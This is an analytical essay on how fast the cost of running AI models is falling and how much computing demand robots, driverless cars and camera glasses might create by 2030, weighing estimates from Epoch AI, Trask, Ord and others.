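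The cost of reaching a given score fell about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on an exam of PhD-level science questions at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched it at 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop. The 75% is adjusted for lucky guesses and corresponds to 81.25% of answers correct, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*.

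| What Roodman and Bye measured | Fall in cost per year |
|---|---|
| Average over all five benchmarks | 13 times |
| Games and puzzles | 7 to 10 times |
| Maths | 16 to 19 times |
| A score that a model has only just reached | 75 times |
| The same score two years later | 4.7 times |

One possible reason for the slowdown is that a company can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The report includes no test of this explanation.

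Earlier estimates covered a wider range. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an Epoch AI finding that prices per token fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level of performance, and another group's estimates of 24.5 on one maths benchmark and 3.23 on another. Epoch AI doubts its older trend in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), because the trend ignores models that produce long reasoning before answering and is unusually vulnerable to models having trained on the test questions.

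The newer figure has some of the same problems. Developers may still train models specifically for well-known tests, and few customers switch every time a cheaper model appears.

Prices may also fall because companies sell at a loss, as a reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected, but this can explain only a small part of the drop. Selling at half of cost lowers the price twofold once, while a 13-fold drop each year for three years comes to about 2,200-fold. Anthropic's margin instead rose from −94% in 2024 to about +40% in 2025, according to Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026), so its costs fell from $1.94 to $0.60 per dollar of revenue. If it sold a similar mix of services in both years, its costs fell by a factor about three times as large as its prices did.

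### What the growth of chip capacity implies

Prices combine every source of savings. Figures on the world's stock of chips isolate the hardware. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated the combined capacity of all AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2025 and by the second quarter of 2026. Their capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times. Their rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times. The difference is the gain in useful work per unit of rated speed:

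4.6 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 1.8

The 90% range for the first figure is 4.2 to 5.1, which puts the gain between 1.6 and 2.0. Li's index models requests that each have 262,000 tokens already in the cache and add about 1,000 new ones, so chips with large, fast memory and fast connections to other chips score higher. The index leaves out gains from better software and better models, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article on the findings.

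The true gain may be smaller. When Epoch AI checked its estimates against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. The GB300 and the closely related B300 make up about 47% of the estimated capacity. If both always deliver half the predicted throughput and older chips match their predictions, total capacity grew about 3.5 times instead of 4.6 times, and the gain per unit of rated speed drops to 1.35 times.

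The cost per machine is also likely to fall more slowly. Moving from the GB300 to NVIDIA's next chips, Vera Rubin, should multiply inference capacity per chip by about 2.2, compared with eight for the move from the H200 to the GB300.

### Whether these rates apply to cameras and robots

Every benchmark behind the 13-fold figure tests maths, science or games. Image recognition has a longer record and a slower rate. ResNet-50, a network that Microsoft researchers published in 2015, uses about 4.1 billion operations per image and picks the right category first for about 76% of test photographs. Google's EfficientNet-B0, a smaller version of the network in Carlsmith's estimate, reached about 77% in 2019 with 0.39 billion. That is 10.5 times fewer operations for the same accuracy in about three and a half years:

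10.5^(1 ÷ 3.5) ≈ 2 times fewer per year

This counts only operations, so cheaper chips would add to the saving. On real chips, however, EfficientNet's speed advantage was smaller than its reduction in operations, because the chip had to wait for data from memory more often.

Robot control has no comparable data series. Companies choose their own tasks and keep changing them, so success rates from 2024 and 2026 are rarely for the same job. Peking University's software for running robot models achieved its 8.66-fold speed-up without a new chip, but this may be a one-off gain from fixing inefficient code.

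Some of the savings on text come from shorter reasoning, which does little for a machine that mostly watches, because its camera's token rate stays the same. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Tokens fell 8.6-fold, but the cost fell only about threefold, because each token had become nearly three times as expensive. The closest equivalent for video is fewer tokens per frame, such as Gemini's cut from 258 to 70, or adaptive resolution. Shorter reasoning does help systems like StreamAgent that deliberate about every clip.

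Small models also benefit less from large racks. Based on rated arithmetic speed and price, a GB300 rack should deliver 1.25 times the performance per dollar of a GB200 rack, but SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* measured up to 2.31 times. The difference came from extra memory, which let one rack spread a model with 1.6 trillion parameters across its chips more efficiently. A vision model with 3 billion parameters fits easily on a single chip, so it doesn't need to be spread across several.

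A robot's own computer serves only one user, so memory speed limits how fast it can run a model. *Memory-Bound Inference* works through the case of a model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, on NVIDIA's H100. Writing one token means fetching 14 gigabytes of weights, which takes 4.2 milliseconds, so the chip can write at most about 238 tokens a second and uses less than half a percent of its rated arithmetic speed. A data-centre chip can spread each fetch over many users, but a robot cannot, so faster arithmetic in the next generation of chips would not make it write faster. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes data-centre GPUs, too, as poorly suited to the fastest replies, which matter most in assistants that listen and speak at the same time.

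How long perception stays expensive depends heavily on how fast we assume costs will fall. At the cheapest price on Google's list, sixteen hours of video costs $3.70 at the low setting described earlier and $27,000 at the high one. The table shows how long each cost would take to fall to $1 a day.

| Assumed fall in cost per year | Low setting, from $3.70 | High setting, from $27,000 |
|---|---|---|
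| 13 times (average for text benchmarks) | 0.5 years | 4.0 years |
| 4.7 times (abilities two years old) | 0.8 years | 6.6 years |
| 2 times (operations in image recognition) | 1.9 years | 14.7 years |

At the low setting, cost stops being an obstacle within two years on any of these assumptions. At the high setting, that takes four to fifteen years, and the choice of setting matters as much as the choice of rate. The table also assumes that the cheapest model on the list today is good enough. Even the best models follow live video far less accurately than people do, so nobody yet knows what human-level perception will cost at first or how fast that cost will fall.

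### Energy, memory and heat

Moving data takes far more energy than calculating with it. A 16-bit multiplication uses about 1.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Reading eight bytes uses 10 to 100 picojoules from a cache on the chip and 1,300 to 2,600 from separate memory chips. These figures come from older hardware. The stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in AI chips uses about a quarter as much energy per access as those separate memory chips, but the gap remains large.

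This matters most for a device that runs on a battery. Suppose that glasses or a phone run a model with 3 billion parameters at one byte each, and that it writes 20 tokens of notes a second, as ThinkStream can. It has to fetch 3 gigabytes for every token:

20 tokens × 3 gigabytes = 60 gigabytes per second

60 × 10⁹ bytes × 1,300 picojoules ÷ 8 bytes ≈ 10 watts

At a quarter of the energy per access, the power needed falls to about 2.4 watts. With nothing else running, a 15 watt-hour phone battery would then last about six hours, up from an hour and a half at the older energy per access. Reading the video takes much less power. At one frame a second, the chip can fetch the weights once for all 258 tokens, which takes half a watt even at the older energy per access, and the arithmetic takes about 0.4 watts at the Jetson Thor's rated efficiency. An always-on device could therefore save more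 energy by writing fewer notes than by processing fewer pixels.

Heat also limits how much power a device can use. A phone can give off only a few watts for long without becoming uncomfortable to hold, and glasses have less surface and sit against the skin. A larger battery would extend the running time but would not raise this limit.

Memory is improving more slowly than arithmetic. Akash Network, a marketplace for computing power, cites a 2024 study by Gholami and co-authors that found chips' arithmetic speed roughly tripling every two years while memory speed rose about 1.6 times. Over six years, that would make arithmetic 27 times faster and memory about four times faster. Memory cells on the chip also shrink more slowly than arithmetic circuits, so designers cannot easily avoid the problem by storing more data there.

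Memory is also becoming more expensive. It accounts for 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that the memory maker Micron expects shortages to worsen in 2027 and 2028 and customers to pay more. Robot makers would compete with data centres for the same supply. The brain runs on 20 watts, which suggests that none of this is a physical limit. The fastest gains so far have come from software and smaller models, which do not depend on cheaper memory.

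### Trask's argument that most demand is waste

The AI researcher Andrew Trask, in *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*, believes that the savings have barely begun. He reasons that if a new version of an algorithm gets the same result with a tenth of the computation, 90% of the old version's computation was waste. Costs have been falling about tenfold a year, mostly through software. He thinks AI companies had sensible reasons to tolerate the waste, since a company in a race may prefer to spend $100 million and finish training in three months rather than spend $10 million and finish in eight.

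He takes models like GPT-3 as his baseline and compares them to a badly run library.

| Source of waste | Trask's comparison | Possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| Applying too many weights to each token | Reading every book in the library to answer a question about chess | 4,000 to 39 million times, beyond what mixture-of-experts models already save |
| Models larger than their knowledge requires | Buying extra shelves because nobody knows how to sort the books | 10 to 40 times |
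| Retraining from scratch | Rebuilding the library to add a shelf | Nearly all training, which he puts at 5/7 of leading companies' computation |

Removing all training leaves 2/7 of the computation, a saving of 3.5 times, so his totals are:

lowest: 3.5 × 4,000 × 10 = 140,000 times

highest: 3.5 × 39,000,000 × 40 = 5.46 billion times

Trask admits that the range is wide and rests on intuition. He calls a 10⁵- to 10⁷-fold reduction very plausible and warns that it could arrive as suddenly as a software update, leaving the industry with far too many chips.

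The largest factor has the weakest support. Trask first divides a library's books among 50 sections, using an average American library for the low case and all the world's books for the high one, and then divides the books into pages. His figures for these two steps multiply to between 193,000 and 780 million, and he does not show how he gets from these to 4,000 and 39 million.

The results are also hard to believe when applied to a real model. Kimi K2.6 already uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. Trask's lowest estimate for the first two rows would reduce that to 800,000, a hundredth the size of the small network that positions the joints of Figure's robots. His highest estimate would leave about 20 parameters. A model could look up facts elsewhere instead of storing them in its weights, but it would still need parameters to interpret the question and the answer.

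Comparison with the brain gives a rough check on how much arithmetic a system can avoid by using only the connections it needs. At the firing rates Carlsmith assumes, a network that applied every weight ten times a second would do 20 to 200 times as much arithmetic as a brain, whose synapses work only when a spike arrives. Mixture-of-experts models like Kimi K2.6 have already cut their arithmetic about 30-fold in this way. The comparison doesn't cover reductions from better training or other ways of computing.

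The analogy of a librarian who can ignore most of the books fits perception worst of all, because a robot has to look at a room before it can tell that it can ignore most of it. The models that control robots are also small. π0.5, for example, has only a few billion parameters, so it has far less stored knowledge to skip than a chatbot does.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, while the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The chip market could still suffer a sudden shock, but this large efficiency gain has not caused one so far.

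Trask is right that current systems waste a lot. Robot software that could be made 8.66 times faster on the same chip was clearly inefficient, and π0.5 kept a Jetson Thor busy for about 22 times as long as its operation count implied. These cases support further savings of ten to perhaps a few hundred times, far less than a million.

### Whether the cost of running models lasts

The philosopher Toby Ord argues nearly the opposite. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, improves it mainly by teaching it to make good use of longer outputs. Those outputs cost money every time the model runs, whereas a company can spread the cost of training over all its users.

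Ord based part of his case on charts that OpenAI published for its model o1. Using 100 times more inference raised the model's score on a maths exam from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, about half as far, so matching the gain from inference would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

In its reply, Epoch AI agrees that running costs are high when an ability is new but doubts they will stay high. It roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it could cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that. Epoch AI also distrusts the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI's charts have no numbers on the horizontal axis and training methods have probably improved since.

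Epoch AI gives two reasons why the fall might slow. Below some size, a model probably cannot have strong general abilities, however well a developer distils it. Heavily distilled models also tend to be brittle, and benchmarks overstate their abilities. Both problems matter more for a robot than for a chatbot, because a robot that works well in a test kitchen may have to work in a very different one the next day.

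An always-on machine has the cost structure Ord describes, since it uses computation for every hour it watches. Whether its bill falls depends on whether the owner keeps the same level of ability each year or moves to a better model. The best chatbots have not become much cheaper to use. Tom's Hardware reports that a task on one index of AI ability cost an average of $3.14 with Claude Fable 5 and $3.69 with its successor, Fable 5.1. Gartner (2026), a research and consulting company, predicts that the inference cost of each agentic workflow will rise more than fivefold through 2028, because companies use cheaper models to do more steps.

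Better models do not always need bigger budgets. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that AI's capabilities doubled about every three months even among models that stayed under strict cost limits.

Whether a robot's savings in computation go toward a larger model depends heavily on what it can already do. A warehouse machine that picks items with over 99% reliability has little use for a larger model, so its owner can keep the saving. Makers of robots that fail at most household tasks will probably use each saving to run a larger model on the same chip. Those robots would then become more capable while their computation, limited by the power budget inside the machine, stayed roughly constant or grew as chips improved.

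## How many machines, for how many hours

A pair of glasses that watches for one hour a day adds a sixteenth as much to demand as a pair that watches for sixteen. "Machines in use" in the demand identity is therefore a product:

machines in use = machines in existence × hours of use per day ÷ 24

Factory capacity limits how fast the number of machines can grow. The hours each machine runs depend on what it can do and on whether people want it switched on.

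### How fast factories could build robots

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how many robots the world could produce if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They extrapolate current output, compare it with past surges in the production of complicated goods, and then count the factories and parts that robot makers would need.

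Output of humanoid robots has doubled about every six months. If this trend and those for other robots continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids and 24 million quadrupeds (four-legged robots) by 2031. Denain and Rivière distrust the humanoid figure, because the trend starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. They trust the quadruped trend more, because companies already use quadrupeds for inspection and security. Chinese makers sell the simplest ones for about $1,600, over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics charges.

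For the surge, they looked at cases where a war suddenly raised demand. The multipliers below compare each year's output with the year before.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
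| Small piloted drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases. They suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027, when factories would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Three years of faster growth would raise that to between 10 and 30 million a year.

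The need to build factories would delay this growth more than cap it. A new plant takes six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with around 40,000 people to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

Parts are the tighter limit. A reducer is a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb slowly and with force. A fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year:

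3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Cycloidal reducers give the same limit, since the world makes 2 million a year and each humanoid needs four. The practical limit is lower, because these ceilings assume that robot makers could buy every reducer. Dexterous hands could also triple the number each robot needs. But reducers can be made without the clean rooms that chips need, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10 to 30 times by 2030. Cameras are no obstacle, because factories already make 7 billion a year.

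| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time | Yearly rate at end of 2030, clearly achievable | Yearly rate at end of 2030, harder but plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | no separate figure | no separate figure |
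| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | no figure | no figure |

The 2030 columns assume the surge in demand, so they show what factories could do and are not a forecast. They also assume people run the expansion. Robots that help build other robots could shorten the timeline, though probably only after the first few waves of production.

### Machines in use now

The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, 5.3 times as many as a year earlier (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026). Another firm, Counterpoint, counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter and more than 38,000 over the first nine months (ITHome, *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力*, 2026). That puts its first-half total at about 22,000, somewhat below IDC's. Counterpoint's nine-month count plus the 16,000 made in 2025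 gives roughly 55,000 humanoids. Doubling every six months would mean about 64,000 in 2026, including some 26,000 in the last quarter, so growth has probably slipped below that trend.

Chinese companies made over 95% of the humanoids shipped in the first half, and 77.9% of the total went to buyers in China, a share that TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) also reports. Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış (Yakında İşletmelerde Görmeye Başlayacağız)* attributes much of the Chinese demand to "robot schools" that the government set up to train physical AI, so part of today's fleet exists to produce training data.

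Manufacturers' own targets are a poor guide. Tesla planned to make at least 50,000 of its Optimus humanoids in 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. That is more than the whole industry shipped in nine months. Tesla was not among IDC's ten largest suppliers for the first half, even though a few dozen robots were enough for tenth place. However, a count of shipments may miss robots that a company keeps for itself. IDC recently raised its forecast for 2030 by half, to 750,000 humanoids, which is still half of the lowest rate Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable after a surge.

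NVIDIA and the ride-hailing company Uber have the best-documented plan for driverless cars. They aim for 100,000 vehicles, starting in 2027, and expect to reach nearly 30 cities by 2028. The calculation below assumes that 5,000 to 20,000 driverless cars and 10 to 30 million camera glasses are in use today. These are rough assumptions rather than counts, and the ranges are wide enough to test how much they affect the result.

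### The load from each kind of machine

The calculation gives every machine a model with 3 billion active parameters, which needs 6 billion operations per token. It uses token rates from earlier sections:

- **Driverless cars** take in 56,000 tokens a second, about the most that one onboard Thor computer could process with this model.
- **Camera glasses** take in 70 tokens a second, Gemini's default of one frame per second.
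- **Humanoids and quadrupeds** take in 1,536 tokens a second, from three cameras read twice a second.

| Machine | Number today | Hours a day today | Number in 2030 | Hours a day in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 5,000 to 20,000 | 12 to 20 | 100,000 to 1 million | 12 to 20 |
| Camera glasses | 10 to 30 million | 0.1 to 1 | 100 to 500 million | 1 to 16 |
| Humanoids | 55,000 | 1 to 8 | 1.3 to 7.5 million | 8 to 20 |
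| Quadrupeds | 300,000 | 1 to 8 | 3 to 13 million | 8 to 20 |

The robot numbers for 2030 include only machines built in the previous three years. The low figure for humanoids is based on assumed steady growth to IDC's 750,000 a year, and the high figure on assumed growth to Denain and Rivière's 10 million. The quadruped figures are based on assumed growth to between 2 and 15 million a year. The numbers of cars and glasses in 2030 are assumptions, except for the low figure for cars, which is the NVIDIA and Uber target. All the hours are also assumptions.

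For the high case for cars today, the calculation is:

20,000 cars × 20 ÷ 24 × 56,000 tokens per second × 6 × 10⁹ operations ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

| Average load (FLOP/s) | Today, low | Today, high | 2030, low | 2030, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | 5.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Camera glasses | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Humanoids | 2.1 × 10¹⁶ | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.0 × 10¹⁸ | 5.8 × 10¹⁹ |
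| Quadrupeds | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 9.2 × 10¹⁷ | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |
| Total | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 5.8 × 10²⁰ |

Driverless cars have the largest load in every column, because each takes in 800 times as many tokens as a pair of glasses and works most of the day. In the 2030 high case, however, the cars' load would fall to 7.2 × 10¹⁹, about half that of the glasses, if developers compressed each camera image to 50 tokens instead of 194.

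Glasses could also need far more computation than all the other machines combined if they processed more visual tokens each second. At 10,320 tokens a second, the rate for the hypothetical design that sees one part of the scene sharply and the rest coarsely, the 2030 high case for glasses would rise to 2.1 × 10²², about 36 times the total for all four kinds of machine in the table. This estimate therefore depends more on whether people wear glasses that process video all day, and on how many tokens a second those glasses process, than on how many robots factories can build.

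The 2030 high total would require about 90,000 GB300 chips running at 65% of their 8-bit rating. That is fewer chips than in Figure's training deal, but the total leaves out the vision encoder and attention. π0.5 ran on a Thor for about 22 times as long as a similar count of operations implied, and the same ratio here would mean about 2 million chips.

Average load also understates how much hardware companies must buy for machines that carry their own computers. A robot that works eight hours a day needs its own chip, which sits idle for the other sixteen. If each of the 7.5 million humanoids had a Jetson T5000, their combined 8-bit rating would be 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, 67 times their average load. Chip sales for these machines depend mainly on the number of robots, while sales for glasses that send video to a data centre depend on hours of use, because many users can share a chip.

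Machines other than these four kinds could add to the total. Factories have installed more than 500,000 industrial robots a year for four years, including 542,000 in 2024 (International Federation of Robotics, *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years*, 2025). If 2 million of them ran the same model as the humanoids for 20 hours a day, they would add 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, twice today's high total. Many repeat fixed movements and don't need a large model, but they are already in use and connected to mains power. Every million privately owned cars that processed video at the driverless cars' rate for an hour a day would add another 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

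Vacuum cleaners and drones would probably matter less. If 100 million vacuum cleaners each ran for an hour a day at the glasses' token rate, they would add about 1.8 × 10¹⁸. Many drones fly only briefly, and an attack drone may fly only once.

### Physical AI's share of chip spending

Companies already buy chips for physical AI, the industry's term for AI in robots, cars and drones. Mint's *Nvidia wants to run the world’s robots. China is an eager customer*, a Wall Street Journal article from August 2026, puts NVIDIA's revenue from physical AI at about $10 billion a year. That is about 3.3% of the company's total revenue of $303 billion over the four quarters to July.

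The total matches the company's published results. NVIDIA reported $57.0 billion for the quarter to October 2025, and later reports from NVIDIA and NVIDIA give the other three quarters:

57.0 + 68.1 + 81.6 + 96.2 = $302.9 billion

The $10 billion is harder to trace. The closest official figure is from May, when Colette Kress, NVIDIA's chief financial officer, told investors that physical AI revenue had exceeded $9 billion over the previous 12 months (NVIDIA's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026)). Her prepared remarks in August, on NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), did not update that number, but she said that customers in the car industry had spent $8 billion over 12 months on equipment for their own sites.

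Most of the $10 billion probably pays for training and development rather than chips inside machines. NVIDIA's automotive revenue was $592 million in the quarter to October 2025, about 1% of its total. That is a rate of $2.4 billion a year. Adding the $8 billion from the car industry gives $10.4 billion, close to the reported figure, but Kress did not say whether physical AI includes either amount. Humanoids cannot account for much of the $10 billion, because worldwide humanoid sales in the first half of 2026 totaled only about $740 million.

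NVIDIA's Edge Computing revenue is a rough upper limit on its sales of chips inside robots and cars, because it also includes PCs, game consoles and workstations. It reached $8.2 billion in the quarter to October 2026, up 42% from a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Data-centre revenue rose 110% over the same period, so Edge Computing's share of the company's revenue fell from about 10% to 7%.

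Jensen Huang expects physical AI revenue to grow tenfold within the next decade, or about 26% a year if it takes the full ten years. In August NVIDIA forecast that its total revenue would grow by about 70% in its next fiscal year, and it raised that forecast in November. Physical AI's share of NVIDIA's revenue would then shrink before it grew. Skykiwi's *Nvidia Wants To Run The World's Robots. China Is An Eager Customer* (2026), a longer copy of the Wall Street Journal article, reports that Huang sees self-driving cars as the first robotics application with a large enough market. It also names Intel and Qualcomm as competitors, so NVIDIA's 3.3% only approximates physical AI's share of all chip spending.

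### What else could limit use

Privacy concerns could reduce the hours of use more than the number of devices. An always-on camera records people who never agreed to it. Several US states, including California, require everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it, and employers, schools and hospitals can ban cameras. Even the discreet device that Sam Altman describes would have to monitor everyone who walked into the room. If wearers switched their glasses off at work and around other people, and so used them for four hours a day instead of sixteen, the 2030 high case for glasses would fall to a quarter of its size. Processing the video on the device and storing no images might answer some objections, but the processing would use more battery power.

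Battery life already limits how long smart glasses can run. A pair with a 1 watt-hour battery, and a camera and wireless link that together use half a watt, would run for two hours and need eight charges to cover a sixteen-hour day. Robots are less limited because they can recharge between jobs. A humanoid that alternated 4.7 hours of work with two hours of charging could work about 17 hours a day.

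Price affects how many robots people buy. IDC's average price per humanoid fell from $37,000 to $29,600 in a year, according to Webtekno. The new price is close to that of an industrial robot, which is about $31,000 if we divide the $16.7 billion market in the International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) by 542,000 robots. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, assumes that costs fall about 20% each time production doubles. Humanoid shipments doubled about 2.4 times over the year, so under his rule the price would have fallen 42%, but it fell only 20%. The average covers many different models, and manufacturers may not pass on all their savings, so one year's data doesn't refute the rule.

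A robot's cost per hour depends on how long it works each day. A $29,600 humanoid that lasts three years and works eight hours a day costs about $3.40 an hour, before repairs, electricity and supervision. Epoch AI finds that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. At five times slower, an hour's worth of human work would cost about $17, or about $7 if the robot worked 20 hours a day, so owners have good reason to run useful robots for as many hours a day as possible. A slower robot also needs more computation for the same work, because at that speed it has to process what its sensors pick up for five hours to do one hour of a person's work.

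Whether robots can work those hours may depend on their reliability. Counterpoint found that most of the growth in humanoid shipments came from jobs such as greeting visitors in theme parks, shops and reception areas. Agibot, the largest manufacturer, expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks in China by the end of 2026. Humanoids are still at the trial stage in factories and warehouses, where Counterpoint expects more noticeable growth in the first half of 2027. A robot that attempts 100 tasks a day and succeeds at 95% leaves five for someone else to fix. Until that number is close to zero, many robots will work only while people are nearby, about eight hours a day instead of twenty.

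## Forecasts of total demand

The robots, cars and glasses likely to exist in 2030 would use only a small share of the world's AI chips if they processed tokens at the rates of current products. Forecasts of a lasting shortage therefore depend on either fast growth in text and coding or much richer sensory streams. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, from May 2026, extrapolates growth in text and coding. mithils3 starts from the same figures and adds sensory streams from the eyes and fingertips of five billion robots.

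### How much the world's chips can process

Epoch AI asked how many tokens a second the world could produce if every GB200 and GB300 chip ran Kimi K2.6. NVIDIA had sold about 3.4 million of these chips by the end of 2025, and they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

For each rack of 72 chips, the calculation compares the time the arithmetic takes with the time it takes to move data in and out of memory. A chip can do both at once, so the longer time sets the pace. Suppose that B users share a GB200 rack, and that each sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000:

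arithmetic: 1.5 × B milliseconds

memory: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

The rack spends the 869 milliseconds fetching the model's weights for each output token, however many users share it. With few users, memory limits the speed, and an extra user adds little delay. The fetching and arithmetic times become equal at about 870 users. Beyond that, arithmetic limits the speed, and extra users slow everyone down. The rack then produces 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or about 670,000 a second. Real test runs were slower, and adjusting for them lowered the estimate to 400,000.

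Longer requests cut the output sharply because the chips spend more of their time processing input. The last column below is each output figure multiplied by the corresponding number of input tokens.

| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all racks | Input tokens per second, all racks |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 160 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 150 billion |
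| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 64 billion |

Output falls 40-fold from the top row to the bottom, but input falls only 2.5-fold. A machine that watches and rarely speaks uses almost only input, so the range for perception is much narrower than the 500 million to 20 billion in Epoch AI's summary.

The world's total arithmetic speed is growing 3.4-fold a year and its total memory speed 4.1-fold. The slower-growing of the two limits supply in the long run, which is the basis for the 3.4-fold growth in supply.

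### Demand for text and code

No one publishes a figure for total token demand, so Epoch AI used substitutes. Google processes about 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products. Exponential View, a technology newsletter, put the total for all providers at about 5 billion a second. Both figures probably include input as well as output, and both had been growing about tenfold a year.

Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens software engineers might use. Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 25 million output tokens at Kimi K2.6's prices. Meta's 85,000 employees averaged about 1 million each a day. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in one survey used AI daily. If 47% of all software engineers used AI daily, they would need about 200 million output tokens a second at Meta's average and 4 billion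 at Apple's limit.

With demand growing tenfold and supply 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply almost triples each year. Demand would pass the capacity of these racks in 1.5 to 4.3 years for short requests and in 0.4 to 3.2 years for requests of 25,000 tokens. For the longest requests, it has either passed capacity already or will do so within a year. Counting the other 60% of the world's chips would add about ten months to each of these times.

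The tenfold rate is the weakest input. Google's counts rose 6.7-fold in the year to May 2026, and at that rate the range for short requests becomes 2.4 to 6.8 years. Epoch AI calls all its proxies imperfect. It does not know how large the models behind the tokens are, providers have changed their prices, and better efficiency creates new uses but also lets small models replace large ones. It expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models while everyday users move to smaller ones, which improve fast enough that these users need not lose any capability.

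None of the substitutes separates video from text. mithils3's claim that the curves do not count a single pixel is probably too strong, because Google's total covers all its products, including those to which people send photographs and videos. But most of the evidence comes from chat, search and coding, and none of it covers cameras that run continuously.

### One humanoid for every waking person

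mithils3 fills this gap with a deliberately simple projection. About two-thirds of the world's 8 billion people are awake at any moment. Each gets a humanoid that takes in 3 million tokens a second:

5.3 billion humanoids × 3 million tokens per second ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ tokens per second

1.6 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 4 × 10⁹ (demand today) = 4 million

Google's token count had grown about sevenfold in a year. At that rate, a four-million-fold increase would take 7.8 years, until 2034. At Epoch AI's 3.4-fold annual rate, it would take 12.4 years, until 2038. Demand would be met by these dates only if every additional token went to the humanoids, with none for growth in text.

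The arithmetic is right, and so is the essay's figure that ten seconds of everyone's eyesight would take Google's whole fleet almost four years to process. mithils3 also points out that having one humanoid for every ten people would bring the date forward by only about a year, because sevenfold annual growth gives a tenfold increase in 1.2 years. For the same reason, a date in the 2030s is weak evidence of whether people will want five billion humanoids or half a billion.

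The main mistake is the figure of 4 billion that mithils3 gives for all of today's inference demand. That figure is the top of Epoch AI's range for software engineers, and it assumes a level of use that few of them have reached. It also counts only output tokens, while the 1.6 × 10¹⁶ tokens for humanoids are all input. The figure happens to be close to Exponential View's 5 billion for all providers, so it is a passable measure of how many tokens the world uses.

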